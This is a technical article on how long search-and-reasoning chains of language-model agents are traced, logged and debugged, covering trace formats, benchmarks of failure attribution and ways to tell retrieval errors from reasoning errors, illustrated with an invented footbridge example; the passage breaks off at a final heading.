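# Tracing and debugging long language-model reasoning chains that combine retrieval and inference

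## How a language model answers by searching and reasoning in turns

Tracing and debugging a language model's work means recording the steps that led to an answer, finding the step where an error entered, and testing whether correcting it would have changed the answer. This became more necessary as models took on harder questions. Many systems now search for documents, write out reasoning about the results, and search again, continuing for dozens of steps before they answer, rather than relying on memory alone.

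A language model is a program that takes text as input and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps to produce a sentence or a whole report. The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can take as input at one time. The next token depends only on the input text, the model's parameters (the numbers set during training) and any randomness in how the software picks.

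A retriever is a search component: it takes a query and returns the passages in a collection that score highest against it. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, joined a retriever to a language model. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. One network turned each chunk into a vector (a list of numbers), another did the same for the question, and the retriever returned the chunks whose vectors had the largest inner product with the question's. The language model then received the question and a chunk joined together, so that each token of the answer had the probability

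$$p(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1}),$$

where $x$ is the question, $z$ the retrieved passage and $y_{1:i-1}$ the answer so far. The system did this for each of the top passages and weighted the results by the retriever's scores.

A model that retrieves documents can draw an answer from its parameters or from the documents, and it is not obvious from the answer which one it used. On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues found that their model answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved document contained the answer. So the presence of a passage in the context doesn't prove that the answer came from it.

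### The loop

Retrieving once, with the question as the query, fails when the result of one search is needed to write the next. Someone who wants to know where the designer of a certain bridge worked cannot search for the employer until a first search has identified the designer.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) set out the loop that most later systems follow. The model writes a thought (reasoning text) and then an action, such as a search query. The software runs the action and appends the result to the context, and the model writes its next thought. A thought has no effect outside the context, but it influences everything the model writes afterwards. In the question-answering version, the model could search for a Wikipedia page and receive its first five sentences, look up the next sentence containing a given string, or finish with an answer. Yao and colleagues stopped the loop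 after seven rounds on one dataset and five on another, because more rounds did not improve the results.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AgentIR*, write the whole sequence as

$$H_T = (\tau_1, a_1, o_1, \dots, \tau_t, a_t, o_t, \dots, \tau_T, a_T),$$

with $\tau$ for a thought, $a$ for an action and $o$ for the result, or observation, that comes back. The last action, $a_T$, is the final answer. The model draws each thought and action from a distribution that depends on all that came before:

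$$\tau_t, a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}).$$

One of their examples shows how much a late step can depend on earlier ones. At turn 8 of a search for a musician, the model issued the query "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric". On its own the query is nearly meaningless, and an ordinary retriever treated it as a search for video game studios. The thought before the query contains the missing context. Earlier searches had identified an award in the question as the Grammy, and the model had guessed, from its parameters and not from any document, that the musical subgenre was progressive house. The guess was right, but a wrong guess would have influenced the search just as much.

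A step can depend directly on all earlier steps only while they fit in the context window. Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026), in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, therefore write $\pi(\cdot \mid f(H_{t-1}))$, where $f$ either joins the complete history or summarizes it. *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them* (2025) treats summarizing as one of the agent's actions. A search adds the thought, the query and the results to the context, and a summary replaces the accumulated history. After that, an earlier passage can affect the answer only through what the summary kept of it.

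A *chain* is the whole sequence of thoughts, queries and retrieved results that leads from a question to an answer. A *step* is one item in that sequence, so a turn of the loop usually contains three steps. Jiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor-RAG*, also list reasoning, searching and taking in information separately. A *trace* is the stored record of a chain, and it may hold more or less than the model received and produced.

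### The main forms

ReAct relied on prompting. For one dataset, six handwritten examples in the context showed the model the format. Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Search-o1*, applied the loop to reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before they answer. They had noticed that one such model wrote "perhaps" more than 30 times per answer on hard science questions, and took this as a sign of missing knowledge. In Search-o1, the model can write a query between two special markers at any point, and the software then pauses the reasoning and runs the search. Because long pages disrupted the reasoning, the same model first reads the documents in a separate pass, together with the query and the reasoning so far, and only a condensed extract goes into the chain. This complicates debugging, because someone reading only the chain can't tell whether a mistake in the extract came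 from a document or was introduced in the separate pass.

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained models to search and reason in turns instead of prompting them to do so. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many chains and training makes the kinds that earn a reward more likely. The reward depended only on the final answer, for example on whether it matched the reference answer exactly. Compared with retrieval-augmented baselines, accuracy was on average 41% higher in relative terms for a model of 7 billion parameters and 20% higher for one of 3 billion. Such a reward does not distinguish a chain that reasons properly from one that reaches the right answer through faulty steps. When the model writes neither a valid query nor an answer, the software inserts a first-person remark into the chain saying that the action was not correct, which a reader could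 mistake for the model's own thought.

Deep-research agents use the loop to produce whole reports. According to *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI's deep research, launched in February 2025, works for 5 to 30 minutes, draws on hundreds of online sources and returns a report with citations, while a sidebar summarizes its steps. Since February 2026 users have been able to follow its progress and interrupt it. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) lists comparable products from Google, Perplexity and Elicit, along with Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deep search, which looks for a specific fact, from deep research, which combines many sources into a report. Both use the same tools: a search that returns titles, addresses and snippets, a fetch that returns the text of a page,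 and a command to stop. Some report-writing agents add stages to the loop. WebWeaver, one of the systems that Soudani and colleagues studied, builds an outline and a store of notes while it searches, then writes each section from the notes, so a claim goes through more steps before it reaches the reader.

These chains are long. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of questions that take many searches to answer, Chen and colleagues found that agents averaged 24 to 42 searches per question, depending on the model and the retriever, or roughly 70 to 125 steps at three steps per search. Not all of these steps are useful. Soudani and colleagues compared seven agents and found that the share of relevant documents retrieved levelled off early in the chain. In one case, the agent took 23 rounds to answer a question whose answer had been available at round 8.

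### An invented example

The following chain, including its people, firms and places, is invented and much shorter than most real ones. The question is "In what year was the firm founded that employed the designer of the present footbridge at Ellerby Lock?"

1. Thought: find the designer of the footbridge.
2. Query: designer of the footbridge at Ellerby Lock.
3. Result: two pages. Page A: Ida Moe designed the present bridge of 1998. Page B: Karl Lund designed the old bridge of 1931.
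4. Thought: the designer is Lund.
5. Query: Karl Lund's employer.
6. Result: Lund worked for Nordbro, founded 1902.
7. Answer: 1902.

The right answer is 1987, the founding year of Strandverk, the firm that employed Moe. In the notation above, steps 1 to 3 are $\tau_1, a_1, o_1$, steps 4 to 6 are $\tau_2, a_2, o_2$, and the answer is $a_3$, with no thought before it.

Checking the answer against its sources will reveal nothing false, since Lund did work for Nordbro and Nordbro does date from 1902. The mistake is in step 4, where the model identifies the designer of the old bridge as the designer of the present one, although page A was already in the context. Steps 5 to 7 are reasonable given step 4. An error propagates when a later step builds on it.

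### Why length matters

A chain of $N$ steps is correct with probability $p^N$ if every step is needed, each step is correct with probability $p$, errors are independent, and no error is later repaired. With $p = 0.95$, that probability is 70% for seven steps and 36% for twenty. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that even with 99% accuracy per step, it falls below one half at 69 steps.

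The formula gives only a baseline. In one pairing that Chen and colleagues tested, the agent made about 26 searches per question and answered 66% correctly. If each search succeeded 95% of the time and all of them were necessary, the formula would give 26%. Part of the difference could come from searches that were more reliable than that or that the answer did not need. Real chains also violate the formula's other two assumptions.

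Errors at different steps are not independent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates this with two steps that each succeed half the time, where the same coin toss decides both. Multiplying the two rates gives a quarter, but the chance that both succeed is a half. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) found a similar gap in long sequences of software requests, which did not involve document retrieval. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, passed 94.9% of the segments when it did them singly. If errors were independent, it would pass twenty in a row about 35% of the time, but the observed rate was 72.7%. Part of the gap may come from the grading, which checked only the last segment and the earlier results that later ones depended on. The other likely reason is that a model that can handle the early segments tends to handle the later ones too.

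A model's dependence on its earlier turns can also reduce its accuracy. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that planting more errors in a model's history lowered its accuracy at turn 100, an effect that context length alone did not explain. Larger models were no less susceptible. The Qwen3 models did not show the effect when they wrote out their reasoning first, so it may matter less for the systems described here, but results from one model family are not enough to establish that.

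The error rate is not constant either. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) starts from the observation that models become less reliable as their context grows, and proposes compressing the context regularly. The decline need not affect every part of a task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) scored three components of a repetitive task separately. Errors in recognizing duplicates increased with length, while a running counter stayed free of errors and the local processing of each item was roughly stable. A single figure for reliability per step would not show these differences.

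Agents can also recover from errors, contrary to the assumption that nothing repairs them. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 agent traces that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the traces where they recovered from every error, 20.6% where they recovered from none, and 18.0% where they recovered from only some. Easier tasks may favour both recovery and completion, so recovery may not explain all of the difference.

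*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses a simple probability model to show how much recovery could matter. In it, a chain is clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean chain becomes contaminated with probability $q$, and a contaminated chain recovers with probability $r$ or fails with probability $b$. With $q = 0.03$ and $b = 0.05$, two of the paper's illustrative values, about one chain in nine would get through 100 steps without failing if recovery were impossible ($r = 0$). If $r = 0.5$, about three in four would. The footbridge chain could also have recovered if the model had gone back to page A after step 6. Step 4 would still have been wrong, but the answer could have been right.

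### What the debugger has to do

Yu and colleagues point out that a correct answer may not come from valid reasoning, and that a wrong answer is little help in locating the failure. Yao and colleagues read a sample of ReAct chains with correct answers and found invented reasoning or facts in 6% of them. Someone debugging a chain therefore has to inspect it, attribute the failure to its source and intervene.

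Inspecting means recovering, in order, what the model wrote and what it received. In the footbridge example, this would show that the model had received page A by step 3, so the search had found the right designer. Attributing means deciding which passage or step was responsible for the failure. Lund's name came from page B, and the model chose it in step 4 and kept using it in steps 5 to 7. The goal is to find the decisive step, which is the earliest wrong step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

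That definition includes a claim about a chain that never ran. Reading alone can't confirm the claim, but a debugger can test it by intervening. Yao and colleagues noted that a person can edit a model's thoughts mid-run to redirect what it does next. Here the debugger would keep steps 1 to 3, change step 4 to "the designer is Moe", and let the model continue. If the new chain finds Strandverk and answers 1987, the evidence that step 4 caused the error is much stronger. If it still ends in a wrong year, correcting step 4 was not enough on that run, and the debugger has to keep looking for the cause.

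## What a trace records and what it leaves out

A debugger can inspect the footbridge chain only if software recorded a trace while the chain ran. Three other kinds of record look similar to a trace but contain less information.

A chat transcript contains what the user and the model wrote to each other. It usually omits the developer's instructions, the passages that searches returned, and anything that one component sent to another. A reasoning summary is a provider's short description of reasoning that it does not show in full, like the sidebar in OpenAI's deep research. It can leave out the inference that went wrong. The full input to a model call is the exact text that the model received. It shows everything outside the model's parameters that could have shaped the output, but only for that call. A complete trace would hold the full input and output of every model call, along with every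 query, result and error, but most traces hold less.

### Spans

Engineers developed tracing software to follow a single request through many programs. Its basic record is the *span*, which describes one operation. A span has a name, a start time, an end time and an identifier. It also includes the identifiers of its trace and its parent, which is the span of the operation that started it. A trace viewer uses the parent identifiers to arrange the spans as a tree.

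OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats so that different tools can read each other's records. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the fields for a call to a model. Related conventions cover retrievals, tool calls and agents. In such a format, the footbridge chain could look like this:

| Span | Parent | Operation | Steps of the chain |
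|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | The whole run | 1 to 7 |
| 2 | 1 | Model call: first thought and query | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | 1 | Retrieval: pages A and B | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | Model call: "the designer is Lund" and second query | 4 and 5 |
| 5 | 1 | Retrieval: Lund's employer | 6 |
| 6 | 1 | Model call: final answer | 7 |

Spans and steps do not match one to one, because the model writes a thought and a query in the same call. The times show which operations were slow or stalled and which searches ran in parallel. The tree does not show which passage influenced which sentence. For example, span 6 comes after span 3, but the answer does not use page A.

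The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI are still changing. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.40 added a span for retrieval, and version 1.41 added reasoning tokens and an operation for invoking a workflow. Wang (2026) reported in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August.

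### The fields a debugger needs

The right-hand column below gives the treatment of each item in OpenTelemetry's conventions.

| Item | Question it helps to answer | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Exact input to each model call, including system instructions | Had the model received the evidence? | Opt-in |
| Output of each model call | What did the model conclude or request? | Opt-in |
| Model version and settings | Are two runs comparable? | Mostly recommended |
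| Search query | Did the search ask for the right thing? | Has its own field |
| Ranked results, with the text as retrieved | Did the retriever find the evidence? | Has a field, but the example contains no text |
| Tool errors | Did an operation fail for technical reasons? | Required if an operation ends in an error |
| Any summary that replaced earlier context | What could the model still see? | No separate field for model calls |

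The model name in a trace may not identify exactly which model answered. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model that the application requested and the model that answered, since the two can differ. In an example from *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 148 annotated agent traces, the span names the model as "claude-3-7-sonnet-latest" and gives an empty list of settings. The paper identifies the version as that of 19 February 2025, but someone with only the span would have to find out which version "latest" referred to on the day of the run.

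Document identifiers have a similar weakness. OpenTelemetry's example of retrieved documents lists only an identifier and a relevance score for each. If someone later edits document 123, the identifier will lead to text that the model never received. Retrievers also often return only a fragment of a document, so a record that page A was retrieved does not establish that the fragment included the sentence about the bridge of 1998.

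The error field also misses some failures. It records a timeout or a refused connection, but it may record a success when a request returns a login form instead of an article. That problem would be visible only in the stored text.

### Capturing and searching traces

One way to capture a trace is to instrument the application, so that its code writes a span whenever it calls a model or a tool. Developers can follow OpenTelemetry's conventions for this, or use OpenInference, the OpenTelemetry derivative that Deshpande and colleagues used. Instrumentation can record operations that involve no model, such as a database lookup, but it misses any operation that developers did not instrument.

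Another method places a proxy between the application and the model. The proxy stores each request before forwarding it to the model, and stores each reply before passing it back. The agents' own code stays the same, and the record contains exactly what the application sent. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* to build TraceElephant, a collection of failed agent runs.

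Someone without access to the application can save only what the product displays, as Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) did with commercial research agents in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*.

| Method | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry conventions, message content off | Times, model names, settings, token counts, errors | The text of prompts and outputs |
| OpenTelemetry conventions, message content on | Also the messages, in the order sent | Text that the software filters out or cuts short; anything the provider does not return |
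| Proxy, as in TraceElephant | Every request and reply, and tool calls where the proxy can observe them | Operations that never appear in a message; anything the provider does not return |
| Saved web pages, as in Zhan and colleagues | Displayed plans, queries, addresses, summaries and citations | Model inputs, settings and undisplayed steps |

Consistent fields let a developer search thousands of traces at once, for example for all runs in which a tool timed out or a particular document came back first. Such searches break when field names change. Version 1.37 of the conventions replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name", but OpenTelemetry tells existing software to keep producing its older format by default, so a search on the new name alone will miss some runs. Greptime reports that OpenTelemetry also stopped recording each message as a separate event because long conversations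 produced so many events that developers struggled to query and connect them.

Finding every chain with a mistake such as confusing two bridge designers requires a person or a language model to read the text, because no database field records that kind of mistake. The length of the traces makes this difficult. In the question-answering part of TRAIL, Deshpande and colleagues measured an average of about 287,000 tokens per trace and a maximum of 7.5 million, using GPT-4.1's tokenizer. The traces in the software-repair part were too long for three of the eight models they tested. Chen and colleagues let their debugging agent read selectively, by listing the outputs of all steps or opening the input and output of a single step. For a large collection, a developer could narrow the set with a database query, then have an agent read the remaining traces this way.

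### How much missing inputs matter

TraceElephant directly measures what a debugger loses when a trace is incomplete. Chen and colleagues collected 380 runs from three systems and kept the 220 that failed. Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task, produced 85 of the failures, and Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed set of specialized agents, produced 91. Both worked on GAIA and AssistantBench, two sets of tasks that involve looking things up and using tools. The other 44 came from SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software.

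Each trace is a JSON file. One part describes the whole run: the task, the system's name, design and code, and the agents with their prompts and tools. The rest is a list of steps, each with a number, the name of the agent that acted, its complete input and its output. If the agent used a tool, the step also includes the tool's name, the arguments, the raw result and whether the call succeeded. For the model call that chose Lund, the input would contain the question, the earlier thought and query, and both pages. The output would contain the wrong conclusion and the new query, and the tool record would contain what the query returned.

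Three people experienced in debugging such systems labelled the responsible component and the decisive step in every trace. They defined the decisive step as the point at which failure became inevitable. If a verifier missed an earlier mistake that it should have caught, they assigned the label to the verifier. Before discussion, the annotators' agreement on the step was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They then settled the uncertain cases together.

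The researchers used GPT-4o as an automated debugger. They gave it the failed traces and the correct outcome of each task, and removed parts of the record to see how its accuracy changed. It ran either as an agent that chose which steps to open or with the whole trace in a single prompt.

| Information available | Component, selective reading | Step, selective reading | Component, single prompt | Step, single prompt |
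|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| No description of the run | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| No step inputs | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Neither | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.16 |

With selective reading, step accuracy fell from 0.30 to 0.17, a loss of about 43%. The paper reports the same gap as 76% because it measures the gain over the lower number. Removing the inputs lowered accuracy more than removing the description of the run. The component was easier to identify than the step from an incomplete record, probably because an agent's outputs often reveal its role.

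The footbridge example suggests why inputs matter. Suppose the search tool returned both pages, but the software cut the results short and passed only page B to the model. Choosing Lund would then be understandable, and the developer should fix the software. If the model received both pages, its reasoning is at fault. The outputs, including the tool's raw results, are identical in both cases, so the developer needs the recorded input to distinguish them. Chen and colleagues found a similar problem in Who&When, an earlier benchmark of 184 failures that records agents' outputs without their inputs. They judged that in at least 21% of its cases, a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from the record.

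The experiment used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A newer model might make better use of the inputs, which would widen the gap, or guess better without them, which would narrow it. The annotators worked from full traces, so some of their labels may depend on details that the reduced traces lack, which would account for part of the measured loss. Still, the pattern held for both ways of reading. Better records solve only part of the problem, since the debugger picked the wrong step 70% of the time even with the full trace.

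### Gaps that remain

A proxy can store only what the provider returns, and some providers return just a summary of the model's reasoning, or none at all. Step 4 of the footbridge chain would then be missing from the trace, leaving pages A and B in the input and a query about Lund in the output. Someone debugging the chain could infer that the model had settled on Lund, but could not see whether it had overlooked the word "present" or mixed up the dates. A count of reasoning tokens shows only how much the model wrote before the query. The full text would help here, although written reasoning may not reflect what determined the answer.

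Context compaction, which replaces the history with a summary, creates another gap. Suppose that after step 4 the software replaced everything with the sentence "The present footbridge's designer is Lund." Page A would be gone from the context, but someone reading a log that simply joined all the messages could think the model was still able to reread it. The trace should therefore record the summary, the text it replaced and when the replacement happened. A proxy will capture all of this if the application writes the summary through an ordinary model call, but the developer may see none of it if the provider compacts the context on its own servers.

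Sub-agents have a similar effect. A main agent may send a research question to another agent and receive one paragraph in return. The main agent's trace records that paragraph, much like a retrieved passage, but not the searches behind it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extends the format for model calls to agents, so a sub-agent's work can appear as spans beneath the main agent's. This requires the sub-agent's software to write spans and pass on the trace's identifier. A sub-agent run by another company may do neither. Within a single system, the trace must also include any separate reading pass, such as the one in Search-o1.

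Web pages change, so someone debugging a trace who opens an address a month later may find a corrected article, a different price or nothing. A citation could then look invented even though the page once supported it. Saving the retrieved text at the time of the search solves this but uses more storage. A hash, a short code computed from the text, takes little space and can show that a page has changed, but nobody can recover the old wording from it.

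### Rebuilding traces from web pages

Zhan and colleagues faced most of these gaps at once when they studied errors in six research agents, five of them commercial. The commercial agents either had API access that was too expensive or ran on websites that offered no structured logs. They therefore saved the web pages and wrote parsers (programs that extract structured data from text). They used the parsers and language models to separate the mixed reasoning and web addresses into rounds of planning, searching and summarizing, then compared the output with the original pages by hand.

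Two annotators audited 20 chains, examining about 8,800 individual actions and claims, and each pass took 25 to 50 hours of labour. They checked the parser and the later stages of the evaluation. In the first round they found discrepancies in 71% of the units they reviewed. By the third round, after the evaluation prompts were revised, they found them in about 4%. The description suggests that each round reused the same 20 chains, in which case the rate for new chains may be higher than 4%.

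Even a perfect parser would recover only what the website displays, so Zhan and colleagues call their rebuilt chains observable proxies. Grok's web interface showed no planning stage, so they could not score it on planning errors or on later actions built on earlier errors, and they left those cells of their results empty. Counting the missing stage as error-free would have made Grok, the least open agent, look the most reliable.

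### Putting the record into the text

Sometimes even the web page is gone, and only a report pasted into an email remains. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose implicit execution tracing, a form of watermarking for such cases. It hides a statistical signal in the generated text so that an auditor can later work out which agent wrote which part.

Each agent has its own key. Before the software picks a token, it uses the key and the preceding tokens to shuffle the vocabulary, then slightly raises or lowers the tokens' scores according to a pattern that also depends on the key. A reader should not notice the difference. An auditor who holds a registry of the keys can compute, for each token $y_j$ and each agent $a$, a number $x_j(a)$ that measures how well the token fits that agent's pattern. The auditor averages it over a window of $w$ tokens:

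$$f(t,a) = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=t}^{t+w-1} x_j(a).$$

The average tends to be positive for the agent that wrote the passage and stays near zero for the others. A sustained change in the best-fitting agent's lead over the next best marks a likely boundary between two authors.

Nian and colleagues tested this with teams of four, five and six agents, arranged in a star, a chain or a tree. The method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Two existing watermarks, adapted so that each agent had its own key, achieved 74% to 84%. Two language models asked to guess which agent wrote each token from the unmarked text scored below 33%. The marking did not significantly change accuracy on arithmetic and school mathematics, although 100 problems in each set may be too few to detect a small loss.

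The benefit for debugging was smaller. On transcripts from Who&When, a debugger that read everything at once named the responsible agent in 54.3% of cases when the agents' names were present and 4.2% when they were removed. Using names recovered from the watermark raised this to 24.5%. Accuracy in identifying the decisive step rose only from 9.7% to 10.7%. The test was also easier than the paper's title implies, because only the names were removed and the wording of the agents' messages was unchanged.

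The method works only if every agent cooperates when it writes and someone keeps the registry. Rewriting also weakens the signal. Translating the text into Chinese and back reduced token accuracy by more than five percentage points, even when the auditor already knew where each agent's passages began. Nian and colleagues did not test deliberate removal or forgery. For chains that search, the larger limitation is that a watermark identifies which agent wrote a passage but not what that agent had read. A marked report would not show that page A was ever in the context. An answer as short as "1902" would also have too few tokens to measure.

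### The costs of fuller records

Privacy is the main argument against recording everything. A model's input may contain a user's medical question, a company's internal documents or the contents of someone's inbox. An older version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* required software that captured prompts and outputs to let developers turn off the capture, and gave data privacy as the first reason. Under the newer version, software records message content only if someone opts in. The default record of a model call therefore contains less than the record in TraceElephant's most limited condition, which kept the agents' outputs.

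Chen and colleagues avoided most of the conflict between recording full inputs and protecting privacy by using public tasks and a browser without personal profiles or cookies. They also filtered out file paths and possible personal identifiers, and inspected every trace by hand before release. Developers can do much the same while building a system, and at that stage the ablation is a good reason to record full inputs. Privacy matters more with real users, but redaction can remove the name that the model confused with another. Restricting access to traces and deleting them early may therefore preserve more of their value than redacting them.

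Storage costs grow faster than the chain does. Each model call receives the chain so far, so a trace that saves every input in full saves the early steps again and again. If each of $N$ calls adds $m$ tokens and nothing is dropped, the saved inputs contain

$$m + 2m + \dots + Nm = \frac{mN(N+1)}{2}$$

tokens. With 30 calls and 2,000 tokens each, that is 930,000 tokens for a chain of 60,000. Software can avoid the repetition by storing each message once and listing, for each call, which messages the model received and in what order.

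Many tracing systems also save space by keeping only a sample of runs. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that should be available when a span starts because they can affect which runs are kept: the operation, the provider, the model and the server's address and port. None of them indicates whether the chain will fail. Keeping a random 1% of runs loses about 99% of the failures. Keeping all runs for a few days and then deleting those that drew no complaint would preserve more of the useful traces, though it would still discard traces of wrong answers that nobody noticed.

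Providers may withhold a model's reasoning because competitors could use it to train their own models, or because it may contain material that the provider would not allow in an answer. Better logging cannot recover this reasoning, but a developer's software can still save the queries it runs, the passages it retrieves and the input it sends to the model. Developers can use these records to check whether the model had received the right evidence before it gave a wrong answer.

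## Telling retrieval errors from reasoning errors

A good trace can help a developer determine whether the model lacked the evidence it needed or had the evidence and mishandled it. The two errors need different fixes, because a better search index won't stop a model from confusing two designers, and improving the model won't help if the search never returns the page it needs.

An overall score doesn't show whether a model's errors come from retrieval or reasoning. *AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,011 multiple-choice questions about scientific papers, with seven tools and fixed limits on tokens, turns and tool calls. It scored retrieval separately from synthesis, which is combining what the model has found. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were within one percentage point of each other in accuracy, but Opus retrieved more and Sonnet synthesized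 better.

### Kinds of error

The examples below vary the footbridge chain, in which the model identified Karl Lund as the designer instead of Ida Moe and answered 1902 instead of 1987.

| Error | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bad query | The query does not ask for what the chain needs next | The model needs Moe's employer but searches for other bridges by Moe |
| Retrieval failure | The query is good, but the retriever returns the wrong documents | A search for Moe's employer returns pages about a different Ida Moe |
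| Ignored evidence | The context contains the necessary passage, but no later step uses it | The model receives pages A and B and continues as if it had only page B |
| Misread evidence | A step uses a passage but draws a conclusion that the passage does not support | The model takes the bridge of 1931 on page B for the present one |
| Unsupported claim | No retrieved document supports the claim | The model names Moe's employer before any search has returned it |
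| Neglected condition | The chain drops part of the question | The model looks for the designer of any footbridge at Ellerby Lock, past or present |
| Propagated error | The step is reasonable given an earlier step, but the earlier step was wrong | The model searches for Lund's employer |
| False source | Retrieval and reasoning both work, but the document is wrong | A page dates Moe's firm to 1978, and the model answers 1978 |

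These kinds of error overlap. Step 4 of the original chain, "the designer is Lund", is an example of all three because it ignores page A, misreads page B and overlooks the word "present". The trace may not show which description fits best, so a developer could record all three and test a correction for each, such as restating the full question before step 4.

An unsupported claim can also be true, like the guess of "progressive house" in the music search from *AgentIR*.

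Bad queries and retrieval failures both leave evidence missing. To distinguish them, a developer can keep the retriever and change the query. Soudani and colleagues describe a case in which the agent Tongyi DeepResearch spent 89 rounds on generic queries about actresses who had faced prosecution over a play, and retrieved none of the 12 relevant documents. In another run on the same question, a query from a separate model about the Greek military junta immediately returned five key documents, so the original queries were at fault. Evidence can also be missing from the collection itself. On a different question, the collection contained nothing about which university a film director had attended, so no query could have found it.

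### When the source is false

A false source is hard to detect because every step in the chain can be sound. If a page gives the wrong founding year for Moe's firm, a model can identify Moe, find her employer, read the page correctly and still answer wrongly. The answer will match the page, so a developer needs a second source or a reference answer to notice the error.

Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) created such cases deliberately in *When Failures Propagate*. They changed one fact in a document that an agent had retrieved, left the rest of the document relevant, and let the agent continue. Where possible, they changed the answer itself or a name that the agent had carried into a later query. They recorded the original fact and its replacement, so a program could classify the results. The agent resisted the false fact if its answer was correct, absorbed it if a wrong answer contained the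 false value, and was derailed if the answer was wrong in some other way.

The study then measured how well automatic debuggers could locate the altered fact. A hop is one link in a multi-part question, such as the link from a bridge to its designer. When the false fact was at the second hop, a language model that read the trace picked the right hop in 49% of 51 failures. The model had been given the correct answer, which a developer often doesn't have.

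### Doctor-RAG's coverage test

Doctor-RAG, which Jiao and colleagues published in April 2026, narrows down the possible errors before it looks for one. It starts with a chain whose answer does not exactly match the reference answer. A language model reads the question and all the retrieved documents, and judges whether the documents suffice to answer the question. This is the chain's evidence coverage:

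$$\mathrm{Cov}(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the documents suffice} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $y$ is the chain. The diagnosis may then use only the error types that are consistent with the result.

| Error type | Permitted when coverage is | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Format error | Complete or incomplete | The answer is right in substance but in the wrong form |
| Reasoning error | Complete | The model drew a wrong conclusion from sufficient documents |
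| Retriever error | Incomplete | A good query did not return the relevant documents |
| Search error | Incomplete | Faulty reasoning led to a wrong or incomplete query |

Finally, the model chooses a type and, where the type requires it, the earliest step that it considers wrong:

$$k^{\dagger} = \min\{k \mid \rho^{(k)} \text{ is erroneous}\},$$

where $\rho^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th step. Doctor-RAG keeps everything before that step and chooses a repair to suit the error type.

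In one example from Jiao and colleagues, an agent had to say whether Pulandian District or Kaiyuan is further south in China. It retrieved documents placing Pulandian in the south of Liaoning province and Kaiyuan in the northeast, but answered Kaiyuan. These documents fully covered the question, so the test classified the mistake as a reasoning error rather than a retrieval error.

The documents in the footbridge chain identify both designers and describe Lund's employer, but contain nothing about Moe's. Coverage is incomplete, so the test rules out a plain reasoning error. The query was for Lund's employer and the retriever returned it, so this isn't a retriever error either. That leaves a search error, which starts with the wrong thought in step 4. A developer who saw only that the evidence on Moe's firm was missing might try to improve the retriever, which wouldn't fix the error.

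To reach this diagnosis, the coverage judge has to infer that the question is about Moe without seeing the reference answer or a list of the documents a correct chain would need. If it makes the same mistake as the agent, it will treat the evidence as complete once it includes the page on Lund's employer. Doctor-RAG would then limit the diagnosis to format and reasoning errors, and the repairs for those do not search for new evidence. A shared mistake is more likely because Jiao and colleagues used the same underlying model as judge and agent.

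The judge also can't determine whether a missing document exists in the collection or whether a retrieved one is true. If a retrieved document is false, coverage looks complete, so Doctor-RAG has to attribute the error to the answer's format or the model's reasoning, although both may be fine.

Jiao and colleagues compared the diagnoses with human labels on three question-answering datasets and three kinds of agent. Agreement averaged 61.6% with complete coverage and 60.3% with incomplete coverage, and ranged from about 50% to 70% across the combinations. If the coverage judgment is right, guessing at random among the permitted error types would achieve 50% with complete coverage and 33% with incomplete coverage, so the diagnosis improves less on chance when coverage is complete. When coverage was incomplete, the system tended to mistake format errors for retriever errors. The models had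 only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and a larger judge might do better. The paper does not report how often human annotators agreed with one another, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous cases.

Pothuru and colleagues tested a cruder version of the coverage idea, which checks whether the documents at each hop contain the words of the final answer and attributes the failure to the first hop whose documents don't. In one experiment with missing, irrelevant or misleading documents, it attributed 96% of failures to the first hop. It was therefore right for 91% of faults at the first hop and for none at the second or third. The result does not apply directly to Doctor-RAG's judge, but it shows why coverage must mean more than containing the final answer. The first hop needs page A, for example, even though that page does not contain "1987".

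### DeepHalluBench

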